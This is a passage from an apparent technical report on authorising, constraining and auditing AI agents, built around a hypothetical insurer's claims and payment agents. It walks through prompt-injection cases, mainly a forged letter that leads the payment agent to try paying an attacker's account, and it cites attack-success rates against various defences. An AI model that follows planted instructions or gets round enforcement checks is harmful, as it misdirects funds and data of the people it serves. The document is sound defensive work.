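Even a correct limit applies to only one token, so ten tokens for 500 euros each allow 5,000 euros in total. To prevent this, the payment service has to keep a running total for each claim. Surapani and colleagues call such controls aggregation bounds and consider them one of the two main unsolved problems in the field, along with enforcement while the agent runs. For a single claim, the insurer can keep the total in one database, but tracking it is harder when several agents spend through several companies' services.

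Most of the insurer's 10,000 daily claims arrive with no employee present. The insurer shouldn't store a long-lived token from Ines for these, because her name would appear in the log beside decisions she never saw. It can instead give the claims agent a small standing authority of its own, approved by the agent's owner and renewed every month. The token service then issues a token for each new claim under that authority.

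Speed should be only a minor obstacle, because the token service would issue fewer than five tokens per second even if the agent needed a new one for each of its 400,000 daily steps. But the agent stops working when the service fails, and anyone who steals the service's signing key can issue a token for any amount. Many token services sign with RSA or elliptic curves, so this key belongs near the top of the insurer's post-quantum list.

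To test the arrangement, an engineer should try to pay 481 euros with the payment agent's token, use the token at the policy database, use it from a machine without the private key and pay the same claim twice. All four attempts should fail. She should then remove the payment agent from the registry and measure how long it can keep making payments.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires and leaves out

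Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created and later donated to the Agentic AI Foundation. An MCP server offers tools such as a database search, and an MCP client in the agent's program requests them. Claude's directory lists more than 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains the protocol's authorisation rules, in force since 28 July. Authorisation is optional, and the rules cover only connections over HTTP. A server that runs on the same machine as the agent takes its credentials from the machine's settings, where engineers tend to leave fixed keys.

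Where the rules apply, the client must name the server it wants a token for and send the token with every request. The server must reject tokens meant for any other service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that a server may not forward the client's token to another service and must use a separate one. Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* explains that the other service might wrongly trust the forwarded token, which creates another confused deputy. The July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids clients from reusing their credentials with a different token service. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes the July changes as clarifications of established OAuth practice, with no fundamentally new concepts.

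The rules would protect the insurer from a common mistake, since the payment service would refuse a token meant for the policy database. A server has to get a new token for the next service, but the rules don't require that token to identify Ines or keep her agent's 500-euro limit. The basic token also works for anyone who holds it.

An agent's permissions can also grow over a long task. When its token lacks a permission, the server replies with the one required. The client then requests that permission along with those it requested earlier, so that it doesn't lose any. An agent that works through 50 claims with one token could therefore end the day with far more authority than any single claim requires, so the insurer should use a new token for each claim.

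Model Context Protocol's *mcp roadmap* (2026) acknowledges the larger gap, which is that authorisation still assumes a person who approves access in a browser, while more and more requests come from agents whose user isn't present. The roadmap, dated 16 November, lists key-bound tokens, workload identities and token exchange as priorities. The next release is due on 30 March 2027 instead of December 2026, and the maintainers don't promise that it will include all of these.

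The Model Context Protocol blog describes a stable extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, that lets a company decide centrally which MCP servers its employees may use. The insurer can use it to stop Ines from connecting an unapproved server, but still has to build the token exchange between its two agents itself.

### Signed delegation chains

Token exchange needs a central service at every hop. Macaroons, a kind of token that predates AI agents, let the holder narrow its own authority without contacting any service. They rely on HMAC, a hash function that also takes a secret key.

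The payment service has a secret key *K*. It computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "pay claims") and gives the result to the claims agent. The claims agent computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "at most 500 euros") and passes *s*₁ and both pieces of text to the payment agent, which can add "claim 4417 only" in the same way. The payment agent can't remove the 500-euro limit, because it would need *s*₀, which nobody can work out from *s*₁. The payment service repeats the calculation from *K* and accepts the macaroon only if the final values match and the payment meets every condition.

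The limit then still applies after the hop, even if the token service is down. But only someone with *K* can check a macaroon, and the calculation doesn't show who added each condition. A chain of digital signatures solves both problems. Each party signs a statement that names the next party and sets its limits, and the payment service verifies every signature and checks that no limit is wider than the one before.

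| | Token exchange | Macaroon | Chain of signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the authority | Token service | Current holder | Current holder |
| Central request at each hop | Yes | No | No |
| Who can check the result | Any service with the token service's public key | Holders of the secret key | Any service with the signers' public keys |
| Evidence of who passed it on | The token service's statement | None | Each party's signature |

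Signature chains will become bulky after the move to post-quantum methods. With ML-DSA at its highest security level, three signatures take almost 14 kilobytes, more than many web servers accept in the request headers that carry tokens. Chains are also harder to revoke, because the hops don't all pass through a central service. The payment service has to check a list of cancelled grants or accept only very short-lived ones.

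The insurer runs all its own agents, so token exchange is the simpler choice. Signed chains make more sense when a garage's agent submits a repair bill and neither company trusts the other's token service. Even then, Surapani and colleagues regard several questions as open, including who may vouch for an agent and how quickly partners learn that a grant is no longer valid.

### Drafts before the IETF

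The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is considering several relevant drafts. OAuth 2.1, which the MCP rules are based on, is also still a draft.

The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) covers authority that crosses from one application to another. The insurer's sign-in system would issue a signed statement about Ines, and the agent would exchange it for a token at another company, such as a document-signing company. Ines would not need to approve anything in a browser. The IETF's OAuth working group has adopted the draft, which reached version 4 on 21 May, according to *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026). MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization already uses it.

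Another draft, AI Agent Authentication and Authorization, treats agents as workloads with delegated authority. Surapani and colleagues note that it emphasizes preserving information about the user for both access decisions and audits. Sharif's *draft-sharif-mcps-secure-mcp-01* proposes additions to MCP itself, including signed messages, "agent passports" and levels of trust. It is an individual proposal, which anyone may submit, and no working group has adopted it. The insurer can reasonably plan for ID-JAG, because it has a working group and users, and wait to see whether a working group or users adopt the passports.

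### NIST's agent identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples from commercial products, published the concept paper on 5 February and took comments until 2 April. Booth and colleagues asked how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. They also asked how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. They plan to produce a practice guide with worked examples. The project's first stage excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so it wouldn't cover whether the insurer should trust the garage's agent.

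The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a conference session on 10 November. The demonstration project was still at the planning stage then. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI".) NCCoE has released a summary of the responses and accepts further comments on a rolling basis.

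In the meantime, NIST has started a series on agent identity, with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. In September, NIST (2026) also completed guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. They cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). The insurer can use the guidelines now for its token service, since an agent's token needs the same protection as any other.

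The US government has the same problem with its own AI agents. US intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the government had no unified way to establish an agent's identity across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The six Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also recommend starting small and considering whether a simpler process would do the job. Until standards mature, containing damage and being able to undo it should come before efficiency. The agencies reason that excessive privileges, unexpected behaviour, dependence between components and gaps in accountability can combine unpredictably, and that the combined risks become harder to notice and contain as agents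 gain authority. Tests offer limited reassurance, because a small change in wording can alter a result and the tests reproduce only part of what an agent meets in real use.

Taken literally, the low-risk limit would rule out much of what companies want from agents. It also fits poorly with the agencies' other recommendations to expand an agent's access in phases, issue temporary credentials for high-impact actions and require human approval when the stakes are high. An organisation that gave agents only low-risk work would have little use for these measures. NIST's concept paper goes further and lists agents that respond to security problems or deploy software as possible subjects for its demonstration, though it acknowledges the higher risk of working with security data.

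A strict limit can also backfire. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy rules drive employees to build agents in secret, using shared keys or their own logins. The insurer would then have agents it didn't know about, running on the borrowed accounts it was trying to avoid. Their remedy is to make registering an agent easier than hiding one.

The risk of a task depends heavily on how much authority the agent has. Suppose the insurer's agent pays 1,000 small motor claims a day, averaging 200 euros, and only to accounts already on file. A daily cap of 250,000 euros leaves room for busy days and limits the worst day's loss to a twentieth of the 5 million euros the agent could otherwise pay out. The agencies are right that the insurer can't prove its agent will behave, but if the payment service enforces the cap, the insurer still knows the most it can lose in a day.

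The insurer should let the agent pay small motor claims within the cap. But because nobody can take back a leaked medical record, it should give the agent injury reports for only one claim at a time, after a handler has approved each request.

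## Checking each agent action before it runs

A valid token shows that the claims agent may send email, but not why it is sending a particular message. The agent needs this permission to write to customers. A thief who plants an instruction in a letter can use it to have a medical report sent to himself, and the mail server will accept either message. To tell them apart, the insurer has to check the recipient, the attachment and the origin of the request before each message leaves.

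A policy enforcement point checks each tool call before it runs. It sits outside the model, and every call has to pass through it. It allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person.

### Borrowed authority

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation. The agent's model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, so a line in a claimant's letter can trigger a payment that the agent, but not the claimant, has authority to make. The possible damage depends on what the agent is permitted to do at that moment, however clever the letter is.

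Many defences work on the text an agent reads instead of checking its actions. Some mark outside material as untrusted or repeat the user's request, and others try to detect and remove planted instructions. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested two of the simpler methods on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which planted text tries to divert an agent from its work. Attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time with no defence, 36.5% with markers around untrusted text and 31.9% with the request repeated.

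PromptArmor is a better filter that uses a language model to clean incoming text. In tests reported in *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0.8%. But an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.8% chance of success, has a 55% chance that at least one works. The success rate also depends on the attack. In AgentLAB, a 2026 benchmark that spreads planted text over several records the agent reads during a long task, 60.3% of attacks got past PromptArmor.

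Newer models resist the familiar attacks even without added defences. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tried 20 banking attacks on each of two undefended 2026 models, and none succeeded. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model passed all the existing test cases the researchers selected but failed 17.5% of the new ones they generated. A perfect score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence of safety. AgentDojo is still useful for comparing defences on the same model.

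### One refused payment

The insurer can write its policy in six rules.

1. Pay only on an open claim, and only to the bank account already on file for it.
2. Pay no more than 500 euros on any claim, counting earlier payments.
3. Pay no more than 250,000 euros a day in total.
4. Email only the customer's address on file, and attach documents only from that customer's claim.
5. Ask a handler before changing a bank account or an address, or opening an injury report.
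6. Let the agent read the other records of the claim it is working on, and refuse everything else.

Suppose Ines asks the agent to settle claim 4417 for 480 euros, and the claimant's file contains a forged letter saying the customer has changed banks.

1. The claims agent reads the letter. The program that runs the agent labels the text as outside material.
2. The payment agent proposes a payment of 480 euros on claim 4417, to the account number in the letter.
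3. The enforcement point reads from the token that the payment agent is asking, on behalf of Ines.
4. It checks the form of the arguments. The amount is a positive number and the account number has valid check digits, so both pass.
5. It applies the rules. The claim is open and the amount is within the limit, but the account isn't the one on file. The label shows that the number came from the letter.
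6. It refuses the payment, returns a short error to the agent and logs the rule and the source of the number.

The agent can then pay the account on file, so the customer still gets the money. Nobody had to recognise the forged sentence as malicious. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a meeting invitation contains an instruction for a calendar assistant to send salary data to an outside address. The request fails because the user had authorised the assistant only to read a calendar.

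A more careful forger would have the agent first change the account on file and then pay the new account. Rule 5 sends that change to a handler. Without rule 5, that extra step would be enough to get around rule 1.

The rules don't stop a claimant who invents a broken mirror and asks for 480 euros to be paid into his own account, because the claim is open, the account is on file and the amount is within the limit. Li and colleagues found the same problem when they tested their finest-grained checks. All five unauthorised actions that got through came from one task, in which the user's own request described the attacker's account as a new landlord's. An enforcement point can confirm that a payment is within the agent's authority, but somebody still has to judge whether the claim is true.

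### Where to put the check

Surapani and colleagues list six possible places for the check, from a guard beside the model to the service that carries out the action. A check near the model can use more information about the task, while one near the service is harder to bypass.

In the refused payment, a check inside the agent's program has the label showing that the account number came from a letter. But another agent can bypass that check by calling the payment service directly. The payment service receives every payment and can compare the account with the file, but it can't trace the number's source without the label. The label matters more for email because some legitimate recipients, such as a new repair garage, aren't on any file. The insurer should therefore check in both places and enforce the limits on money at the payment service.

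The check also has to run separately from the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user and the program that runs it to the operating system, which decides what the user may do. In all four of the popular open-source agents the paper examined, the code that controls access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an intruder who takes over one may control the other. Security advice in the agent's standing instructions is even weaker protection, because text the model reads later can override it.

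An engineer can test the placement of the enforcement point by switching it off and confirming that payments stop. She should then call the payment service directly with the agent's token and an account that isn't on file. If a payment goes through in either test, the agent can bypass the check.

### Sandboxes, allowlists and typed arguments

A sandbox confines the agent's program to certain files, processes and devices. It can keep a hijacked agent from wiping a server's disk, but it doesn't check whether an email belongs to the task. A network allowlist limits the agent's machine to listed addresses. The insurer's agent needs just a few, including the policy database, the mail server and the payment service. The allowlist stops the agent from uploading letters to a stranger's website, but the agent could still email them out through the permitted mail server.

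Both are worth having, but AgentDojo and similar benchmarks mostly measure the misuse of tools an agent is allowed to use, so their attack rates are weak evidence about either. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an incomplete or outdated allowlist can leave an agent with more access than its owner intended.

An allowlist can also name payees, as the insurer's first rule does in effect. *aiAuthZ* tested a payee allowlist on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It blocked seven payments or other calls that the planted text had induced, although the attacks would have failed without it. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. The insurer would lose fewer tasks, because it normally has a customer's bank details before it pays a claim.

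Typed arguments restrict what the agent can put in each field of a tool call, such as a positive amount or a well-formed account number. An attacker's account number can be well-formed too, so the check must also tie the field to a permitted value or source. When Li and colleagues removed this second requirement from their own system, ToolFence, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0% on a benchmark that combines planted text with false entries in the agent's memory.

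### Policy languages and who writes the rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for writing rules about tool names and arguments. A language model writes the rules for each task and updates them as the agent learns more. Ordinary code then checks every call and refuses any that no rule allows. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether an update would permit anything new. Updates that only remove permissions take effect automatically, and the rest need approval. With the older model GPT-4o, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers approved every update automatically.

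Later tests with other models were less favourable. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the banking tasks, 5.6% of attacks succeeded. Most of these exploited requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't name an account, so a rule written from the request alone can't specify who should receive the money.

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested Progent on 15 open-weight models, most of them small, with each model writing its own rules. Attacks succeeded on 14 of them. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, because the larger models followed planted instructions more readily and their rules didn't offset this. The insurer therefore shouldn't let its agent's model write the agent's rules.

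CapLite uses fixed code to derive its rules from the tool descriptions. It accepts a recipient or an amount only if that value appears in the user's request or the user confirms it. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the models completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defense.

NOMOS uses a language model once, to turn a company's written policy into rules, and then runs those rules without a language model. It produced three rules for banking.

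- Pay only people whom the user has named or paid before.
- Accept a new password only from the account holder.
- Make no change that the user didn't request.

With the rules in place, attack success fell from 46.5% to zero, and each decision took about 3 microseconds. The agent attempted the attacker's call in 183 of 432 runs, including some with a second type of attack, and the rules blocked it every time.

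Rules in plain language can go wrong when software enforces them literally. The model turned the instruction to authenticate a customer before any action into a rule that also blocked the two lookups that authenticate customers, so no conversation could start. NOMOS automatically checks for such mistakes. Without these checks, 8 of 14 rules for an airline and 3 of 5 for a retailer could not have worked.

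A rule can also run as written and still block legitimate actions. Yu and colleagues replayed old conversations through their rules and found that one rule would have refused 95.9% of the payment requests in successful tasks. The insurer can likewise replay last month's tool calls through a new rule before switching it on.

AgentBound applies written policies where an agent connects to its tools through the Model Context Protocol. According to Surapani and colleagues, it doesn't require changes to the tool servers, which would suit an insurer that uses other companies' tools.

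### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a 2025 design, keeps outside text away from the model that makes the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts facts from letters, such as an account number. The software that runs the program tags each fact with its source and who may read it, then checks the tags before each action. A planted instruction can change the extracted account number but can't add a step to the program. FIDES similarly labels data by how trustworthy and confidential it is, and enforces its rules without using a model.

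CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, but many ordinary tasks fail. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the program written by the planning model failed to run in up to 68% of attempts, depending on the model. The planning model also has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so someone must document the format of every tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as a modest, one-time job.

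The table compares the main defences. "Tasks completed" covers only runs without an attack, and each arrow goes from the undefended agent's result to the defended agent's result.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed | Added work | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor (text filter) | 21.2% → 0.8% | 66.3% → 63.2% | 1.5 times the running time | AgentDojo, Li and colleagues |
| ToolFence (rules and a reviewing model) | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 1.6 times the running time | Same |
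| CaMeL (data tracking) | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 43.1% | 13 times the running time | Same |
| Tool filter (hides tools the task doesn't need) | 46.5% → 11.8% | 79.2% → 58.3% | One model call per task | AgentDojo banking, Yu and colleagues |
| Progent (rules for each task) | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% | Model calls to write and update rules | Same |
| NOMOS (rules from a written policy) | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% | About 3 microseconds per decision | Same |

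Li and colleagues compared their own system, ToolFence, with its rivals, and Yu and colleagues did the same with NOMOS. The banking results also include only 16 ordinary tasks, too few to establish that fewer of them fail under NOMOS than under Progent.

AgentDojo's scoring can also exaggerate the danger. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that 69 attacks were scored as successful in 4,745 runs under a policy that tracks data. The policy had blocked the attacker's calls in 23 of them, and the other 46 only influenced what the agent wrote.

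For the insurer, fixed rules like those of NOMOS look like the best starting point. The insurer's model has 70 billion weights, and when Yu and colleagues repeated the banking test with Llama-3.3-70B, a model of the same size, the rules cut attack success from 44.1% to zero and task completion only from 37.5% to 35.4%. The type of work matters more than the model. On office-chat tasks, where the agent has to read messages to find out whom to contact, similar rules cut task completion from 90.5% to 14.3%. Claims payments are closer to banking because the right account is already on file.

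None of these defences reliably stops attacks spread over a long task. On AgentLAB, with the same model as in the first three rows of the table, 29.4% of attacks succeeded against ToolFence, 35.2% against CaMeL and 76.3% against the undefended agent. The insurer therefore also needs human approval for some actions and limits on the total damage.

### When to ask a person

If the 300 handlers had to approve all of the agent's 400,000 daily steps, each would get about 1,333 requests a day, or one every 22 seconds over eight hours, which is too many to check properly. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts and warn that frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, though, since most requests are legitimate.

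The insurer can measure the handlers' attention directly by adding fake bad requests to the queue, such as a change to a bank account that belongs to a test team, and counting how many the handlers refuse.

Surapani and colleagues would require human approval only for payments, external messages, deletions, changes to permissions and software deployments. That would still create too many requests for an agent that writes to customers all day, so the insurer's rules allow routine emails and small payments without approval and send handlers only account changes, injury reports and claims above the limit. If these come to 600 requests a day, each handler reviews two.

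The request has to show what the handler is approving. "Allow this action?" isn't enough. For the forged letter, the screen should show the old and new account numbers, the claim, its pending payment and the fact that the new account number came from a letter. The handler should be able to approve the change once, correct it or refuse it. She should also phone the customer on the number already on file, because nothing in the letter can prove that it is genuine.

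Shi and colleagues compared automatic and human approval in Progent. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time when software accepted every new permission, and never when a person reviewed the initial rules and each new permission. Only 6% of updates needed a decision. A reviewer in an experiment is probably more attentive than a handler at the end of a long shift, so the insurer shouldn't expect human review to stop every attack.

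Some systems use a second model for part of this checking. In one test on Llama-3.3-70B, Li and colleagues had a model judge every call, which cut attack success from 45.4% to 7.0% but made tasks take 3.6 times as long. With ToolFence, which uses the second model mainly to review steps that its original plan didn't cover, attack success was 5.1% and tasks took 1.8 times as long. Without ToolFence's reviews, the agent completed 35.8% of its tasks under attack instead of 44.3%, because legitimate steps missing from the plan stayed blocked.

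Yu and colleagues compared their fixed rules with a reviewing model that read the whole conversation before each change to an airline booking. The agent completed about as many tasks either way, but conversations took 74% longer with the reviewing model. When they switched to a reviewing model that a company could run itself, the agent was much less consistent across repeated trials.

Attackers can also fool a reviewing model. Li and colleagues describe attackers who spread instructions over several records until a harmful step looks like a necessary part of the job. The insurer could let a reviewing model decide whether an unusual email is reasonable, but the model shouldn't be able to raise a payment limit or approve a new bank account.

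### Limits on totals

Limits on single payments don't cap the total. Under a 500-euro limit, an agent could still make forty payments of 500 euros and spend 20,000 euros. Yu and colleagues saw permitted payments add up in a test with Llama-3.3-70B, where the user only asked a question but planted text led the agent to make four payments of 10,000 dollars. The rules allowed the payments because the user had paid the recipient before.

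The insurer has to decide which totals to limit. If all forty payments are on one claim, rule 2 stops the second. If they are on forty claims but go to one account, rule 2 allows them all, so the insurer also needs a limit for each account, say 1,000 euros a month without a handler's approval. Payments on forty claims to forty accounts would pass both limits. They would also pass the daily cap of 250,000 euros, because they total only 20,000 euros. A fraud ring could therefore still take money over time, but never more than the cap in one day.

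Keeping a correct total is harder when payments arrive together. Suppose the agent has a daily cap of 250,000 euros and has paid out 249,700 when two payments of 200 euros arrive at the same moment. Each check finds 300 euros left and allows its payment, so the total goes over the cap. ToolFence avoids a similar problem with permissions that allow a fixed number of uses by checking and reserving a use in one step before it sends the call. It marks the use as consumed if the action succeeds and makes it available again if the service confirms that nothing happened. If the result is unknown, the use stays reserved until someone finds out what happened.

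The payment service can reserve euros in the same way. If an agent kept the total in its own memory instead, the total might be lost when the agent restarts, and other agents might not share it.

Li and colleagues also used a set of banking actions to measure how much memory improves the check. When the check considered only which tool the agent was using, it allowed 89% of the unauthorised actions. Checking the source of the data as well reduced this to 85%, checking the stage of the task to 45%, and counting uses to 6%. The checks refused no legitimate action. The researchers added the repeated and out-of-order actions to the set, so the figures show what each check can catch but not how often such attacks occur.

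The insurer can test its limits by simultaneously sending forty payments of 500 euros on one claim to a test copy of the payment service. Exactly one should succeed. An engineer should then restart the agent and send the payments again, and all of them should fail.

### The seven requirements

Surapani and colleagues' September 2026 review sets out seven requirements for authorising agents and compares them with ten families of existing methods.

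| Requirement | What it demands | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| R1: Attributability | A verified chain links every call to the person behind it | Good coverage within one organisation, but the chain breaks between organisations |
| R2: Explicit delegation | Permission names the actions, recipients, time and purpose | Usable parts exist, but no shared way to describe a task |
| R3: Narrowing authority | No agent passes on more authority than it received | Possible, but a receiver using different software can't verify it |
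| R4: Aggregation bounds | Limits cover what several permitted calls reveal together | Only partial coverage from any method |
| R5: Temporal validity | Authority ends when the task does | Tokens expire by the clock, whatever the state of the task |
| R6: Runtime enforcement | An independent control checks every call | Several working systems, but no standard that makes every call pass through one |
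| R7: Tamper-resistant audit | Records are hard to alter and lead back to a person | Good coverage within one organisation, but hard to combine across several |

R4 and R6 are the two main unsolved problems mentioned earlier. R4 needs new methods. Working designs already exist for R6, but getting every agent program and tool to use an enforcement point is difficult. The review also rated three ways of building an agent system: tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, Amazon's Bedrock Agents service, and a hypothetical workflow between two companies. None of the three met R3 or R4 even partially. The ratings are based only on the sources in the review, which may have missed methods that companies use internally.

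The insurer runs all its own agents, so it avoids the problems that arise between organisations. It can meet R6 by configuring the payment service, the mail server and the policy database to reject any call that hasn't passed a check. Its token service can handle R3.

R4 is harder because it mainly concerns information, which can't be totalled like euros. The agent may read a customer's address and the dates of a hospital stay, which together show when the house will be empty. Rules about combinations of tools can help, for example by restricting email after the agent has opened an injury report, but somebody has to think of each combination. *Bounded Agents* (2026) attributes 22% of the failures it analysed to a missing rule of this kind.

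In the meantime, the insurer can use a cruder limit by giving the agent only one customer's records per task and clearing its working memory between tasks. The agent can still work out when that customer's house will be empty, but it can't compile a list of empty houses.

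## Recording agent actions so that they can be reconstructed

When the rules fail to stop a harmful action, the insurer has to work out afterwards what happened, and by then the agent's working memory is gone. The records alone should be enough for an investigator to establish who asked for the action, under whose authority the agent acted, what it had read, what it did, what resulted, and which versions of the model and rules were in use.

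Without a record of the versions, rerunning an agent does not reliably show what it did. Pirch and colleagues explain that a skill, a written description of how an agent should do a job, can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and whatever else the agent has read. Rerunning a December payment in March therefore shows what the agent would do in March, which may differ from what it did in December.

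Changes are easier to trace in ordinary business software, because one user signs in and the log ties each change to that session. When agents pass work to each other, every agent in the chain can have a valid identity while nobody can connect the final call to a person. Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap, and they consider such a call more dangerous than one with no credentials because it passes every formal check and looks legitimate.

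### One payment, field by field

Ines asked the claims agent to settle claim 4417 for 480 euros. The payment agent first tried to pay the account number in the forged letter, but the enforcement point refused the payment. The agent then paid the account on file. A full record of the second attempt follows.

| Question | Field | Value | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Person and request | Ines: "Settle claim 4417 for 480 euros" | Claims system |
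| Whose authority | Delegation chain | Ines, claims agent, payment agent | Token service |
| | Token | No. 90233, up to 480 euros, expires 14:05 | Token service |
| What the agent read | Documents | Letter 3 (outside material), policy record version 7, account record version 2, with a hash of each | Search program |
| | Prompt | The full text | Agent's program |
| What it did | Tool call | Pay 480 euros to the account ending 0931 | Payment service |
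| | Time | 14:03:22.118 to 14:03:22.341 | Payment service |
| With what result | Decision | Allowed under rules 1, 2 and 3, no approval needed | Enforcement point |
| | Outcome | Accepted as payment 88120 | Payment service |
| Which versions | Model | Version 14, with the hash of its signed manifest | Model server |
| | Program and rules | Payment agent 3.2, rule set 12 | Agent's program, enforcement point |
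| Where it belongs | Trace, step and parent | Trace 4bf9, step 6, parent step 4 | Every component |

Surapani and colleagues recommend recording much the same information. They rate the links between an action and the material it was based on as the part that takes the most resources to record and search.

The record needs to identify the model's weights as well as its name, because an engineer can replace the weights and keep the name. It also needs the version number of the rule set, so that a reviewer can check each action against the rules in force at the time. If an insurer raises its payment limit to 800 euros in January, a 600-euro payment that its agent made in December will look permitted under the current rules, even if it exceeded the old limit.

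The refused attempt gets its own record. Without it, the investigator would see a normal payment and never learn that somebody had put a forged letter in the file.

A payment service called by an agent should record the tool call before it moves any money, and the outcome afterwards. If the service crashes in between, the investigator will find a call with no recorded outcome and know to ask the bank whether the payment went through. If the service recorded only finished payments, the same crash could leave money missing with no record of the call.

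### One number through two agents

A trace is the set of linked records for all the steps in one task. When Ines makes her request, the claims agent's program creates a random trace number. Every step gets its own number and also records its parent, the step that started it. When one program calls another, it sends the trace number and its own step number in the request's header, using Trace Context, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard format.

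| Step | Parent | Performed by | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Claims agent | Handle claim 4417 |
| 2 | 1 | Search program | Fetch the letter and the policy record |
| 3 | 1 | Model server | Read them and decide what to do next |
| 4 | 1 | Payment agent | Take over the payment |
| 5 | 4 | Payment service | Pay the account in the letter: refused |
| 6 | 4 | Payment service | Pay the account on file: accepted |

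The investigator can use the bank's payment number to find step 6, then follow the parent numbers back to Ines. The parent numbers also show the order of events when two machines' clocks disagree by a few seconds.

Every program has to pass the trace number on. If the payment agent drops it, steps 5 and 6 start a new trace with no visible connection to Ines. A hijacked agent could also send the trace number of a different claim, because the number is only a label that nobody checks. The payment service should therefore also record the token's number. The token service signed that token and has a record of whom it was for, so the investigator can rebuild the chain from there even if the trace is broken.

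### Shared names for the fields

If one program records the model's name under "model" and another under "llm_id", a search for a model's actions under one field will miss those recorded under the other. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs record and send traces, is trying to make these field names consistent. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* require the record of each agent step (a "span") to include the operation and the model's provider, as well as the agent's name and version and the requested model where these are available. The conventions also recommend recording the model that answered, which can differ from the one requested. When traffic goes through an intermediary, the recorded provider name is only the recording software's best guess.

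Recording the prompt, the reply and the agent's standing instructions is opt-in, because they may contain sensitive information. This default is sensible for privacy but makes investigations harder. An insurer that keeps the default settings will know that its agent called a model at 14:03, but not which letter the model read. The conventions for agent steps also list no field for the delegation chain or the version of the rules, so the insurer has to add its own.

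The names aren't final. The project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). Existing recording software is supposed to keep using the older names unless someone switches it to the new ones, so two of the insurer's agents could follow different versions of the standard. The insurer should store the version each agent used with each record, and send one known test claim through the system after every software update to check that all the fields still arrive.

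Support for OpenTelemetry's trace format is spreading. Anthropic's developer platform began exporting traces in this format in October, as a public beta (Smith, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, 2026). Other agent software needs more work, because engineers have to find suitable places in the code to record operations, match those operations to OpenTelemetry's conventions, test the result and maintain it as the software changes. This takes substantial engineering time for each new framework, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the finished code.

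### Recording what an action came from

A trace shows that step 4 led to step 5, but not that the refused account number came from the letter. The insurer also needs provenance, a record of which inputs each output came from. PROV, the W3C's vocabulary for provenance, has three kinds of thing: entities, such as a letter or a payment order; activities, such as a tool call; and agents, which can be people or programs. A few standard relations connect them. For the refused payment, the insurer would record these facts.

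- The payment order *was derived from* letter 3.
- The tool call *used* the payment order.
- The tool call *was associated with* the payment agent.
- The payment agent *acted on behalf of* the claims agent, which *acted on behalf of* Ines.

Surapani and colleagues point out that following the last relation to its end gives exactly the delegation chain, so one set of records can serve both purposes.

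Provenance is most useful when something turns out to be bad later. If a handler discovers that a garage has been sending forged invoices, the insurer can follow the links from each invoice to every payment, email and summary that came from it. With traces alone, the insurer would have to read every claim involving the garage.

The links don't show which sources mattered. If a model reads ten passages and writes one sentence, the record links that sentence to all ten. The records also grow quickly when a task involves dozens of tool calls and thousands of documents. One remedy in the review is to record full provenance for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest. The insurer could record full provenance for payments, changes of account or address, and anything that involves an injury report.

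### Four places to capture events

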